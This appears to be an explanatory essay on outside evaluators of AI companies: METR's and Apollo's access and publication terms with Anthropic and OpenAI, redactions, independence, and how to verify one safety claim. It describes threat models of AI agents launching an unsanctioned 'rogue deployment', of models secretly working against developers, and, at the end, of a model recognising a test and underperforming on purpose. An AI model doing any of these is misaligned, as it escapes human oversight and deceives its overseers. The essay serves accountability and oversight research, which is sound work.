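METR's own tests are becoming less informative as models improve. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. To assess Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR could use the model for ten working days. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final wording.

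METR saw more of Anthropic's records for its study of how fast the company was advancing. Brinsa writes that between August 12 and October 29, METR received scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and time with researchers, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves. One of the most useful records was the date each model became available to most employees, because it showed progress that outsiders couldn't see from public launches.

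Staff who answered informal polls said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for it to run. An assessor who had only interviewed staff might have badly overestimated the acceleration.

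Anthropic redacted this study heavily, saying it wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had set a higher standard six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that companies' claims about loss of control are still too vague to verify. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Companies could then copy one another's safety methods, and other scientists could tell good evaluators from those too friendly to the companies.

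Her argument is strongest for evidence about safety practices. Anthropic has a reasonable case for withholding a training method that would help its rivals speed up, since publishing it could make the race more dangerous. That reason applies to far less of what an assessor might learn about missed tests, ignored warnings or a monitor's accuracy, although some of those details would help an attacker.

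### Four companies in one assessment

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, it responded to arguments the company had already written. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR made its own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs by itself without anyone's knowledge or permission.

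The work had four phases:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited chains of thought, and private information about how it used and monitored AI.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. The companies decided which of their private information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

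METR asked whether the agents had the means to do harm, whether they had a motive to try, and whether the companies' safeguards would leave them an opportunity. It concluded that they plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one very hard to stop. METR expected this limit to weaken substantially within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

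A company could withdraw at any time before it approved the disclosure of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. If six companies had started and the two with the worst results had left, the public would have seen a report on four companies without knowing that two others had taken part. Companies could also redact or anonymise private information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

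METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither firmly established nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Comparisons would have been especially useful for judging how much developers differ, because METR had seen inside four of them under similar conditions. But some of the companies might have refused to take part in a ranking, and the assessment still showed that the problem wasn't confined to one careless developer.

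### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Amodei promised that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on October 13 that both companies had sought significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they were worried about their trade secrets.

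Two days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto the team's conclusions, a change that Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, but its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

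The new terms are a clear improvement for METR. On October 20, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) were still working under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto their whole review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They based it solely on the company's internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers had to trust METR's account of that too.

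OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Each assessor gets the access OpenAI considers necessary for an agreed task. That access may include source code, training data, saved versions of models and conversations with researchers.

Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, has six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers and whether staff would notice if one did. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internal activity, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. The fourth assessor is Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools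 for examining AI systems.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. OpenAI can also ask Apollo to delay publication.

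The rule about employees protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also makes interviews weaker evidence. If a frightened engineer describes a manager who ignores warnings, there may be no document to prove it. The Columbia investigators learned a lot about NASA from conversations like this.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and thinks OpenAI chose credible partners for valuable work. But he says the agreements fall short of Altman's September 12 pledge to give evaluators the same access as an employee. He notes that OpenAI didn't mention this pledge when it presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies undertook to work with outside auditors or evaluators. He accepts that the agreements may meet the accord. His criticism about the pledge is fair, because an assessor who must agree on the questions in advance can't follow up a worrying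 clue anywhere in the company. OpenAI calls this a first phase, so it could still keep the pledge by widening access later.

Either company could also end the arrangement or let it lapse, and Apollo's pilot has a fixed length. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before Anthropic published its terms, argued that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but those supervisors have legal powers over the bank, while METR can publish a warning but depends on others to act on it.

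### Whether companies act on what assessors find

The largest study of companies' responses, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* from Harvard's Belfer Center, examined 449 evaluation reports that governments, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which 211 were evidence of a possible safety hazard in an identifiable model or company.

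| Findings | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 | 100% |
| With a specific, proportionate public response from the company | 25 | 14% |
| Without one | 154 | 86% |

The study counted a response only if the company had publicly described a specific change, such as a new safeguard, and explicitly connected it to the finding. A company that quietly fixed a problem would be counted as not responding. METR's 2025 review shows that this can happen, since Anthropic revised its report in response to criticisms that METR then dropped from the published version. The 86% is therefore an upper limit on how often companies failed to act, and nobody outside the companies knows how far below it the true figure is.

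The researchers found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 hazards, but binding action in only one case. They suggest formal rules for responding to findings and checking repairs, like those in aviation, medicine and finance. A simple version would give a company 60 days to publish what it had changed, or why it had changed nothing, and let the assessor test any repair. This would also help careful companies, which get no public credit for fixes they don't announce.

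### Who pays, and who is available

An assessor that depends on a company's money may hesitate to criticise it. METR did its work on Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, and by August 2026 it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. It accepts access and free use of models from the companies. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition more easily than the operational one, because it can't do this work if companies stop giving it access.

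METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges is also worried about these ties, and argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from assessing Anthropic. The ties make it harder for outsiders to know what METR chose to leave out of its reports. They don't necessarily make its findings wrong, though, and METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic more than once.

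Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors, and a nonprofit that would audit the auditors under standards approved by the government. From level 3 upwards, they want someone other than the company to pay for audits. Several of them work for METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain from greater demand for audits, but their proposals would also restrict those organisations.

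Money is probably not the main obstacle. A level 1 audit costs an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. At those prices, two level 2 audits a year for each of the nine companies in the AI Safety Index would cost at least $18 million, about a quarter of what METR raised in six months.

Experienced people are much scarcer. Between March and November 2026, METR published at least eight assessments of Anthropic or its models, and the report on four companies. It now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. If METR overlooks a type of fault at one company, it may well overlook it at the other. Using different assessors would reduce this risk, for the same reason that Bowman wants several different tests of a model. But few organisations do this work, and AI developers compete with them for researchers.

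### Checking one safety claim

Suppose the invented company from the first section lets assessors in, and its managers claim that they add extra safeguards to every model before it enters general use by staff, unless it has already scored below 50% on the company's hacking test. This claim is narrow enough to check, and the company's records should contain most of the evidence needed.

| Evidence to request | What would confirm the claim | What would refute it |
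| --- | --- | --- |
| The date on which staff first got each model, taken from access records | Every test finished before that date | Staff had a model before its test finished |
| Test logs that identify the exact version of the model | The tested version is the one staff use | The test ran on a different version |
| A repeat of the test by the assessors | A similar score, below 50% | A score of 50% or more |
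| Records of exceptions to the rule | No exceptions | Someone allowed a model through without a valid test |
| Interviews with test engineers whom the assessors choose | Accounts that match the logs | An engineer who knew of an invalid test or an unrecorded exception |

Assessors should start with the access records, because these records cover every model. If staff received 12 models in a year, one of them without its test, assessors who examined three at random would have only a 25% chance of finding it.

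The company reports that its newest model scored 31%, almost the same as its predecessor's 30%. The log shows that the test ran on last month's version, so the reported score isn't the newest model's. The assessors then run the test on the version that staff are using, and it scores 58%. With 200 tasks in the test, two runs of the same model would rarely differ by more than about 10 percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap. The assessors also interview the engineer who noticed the suspicious score and ask whom she told.

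If both runs had scored 31% on the right version, the claim would have held for this model. The assessors would still have needed to find out whether the model had recognised the test and done badly on purpose. If it had, the company would have followed its rule and still given its staff a dangerous model.
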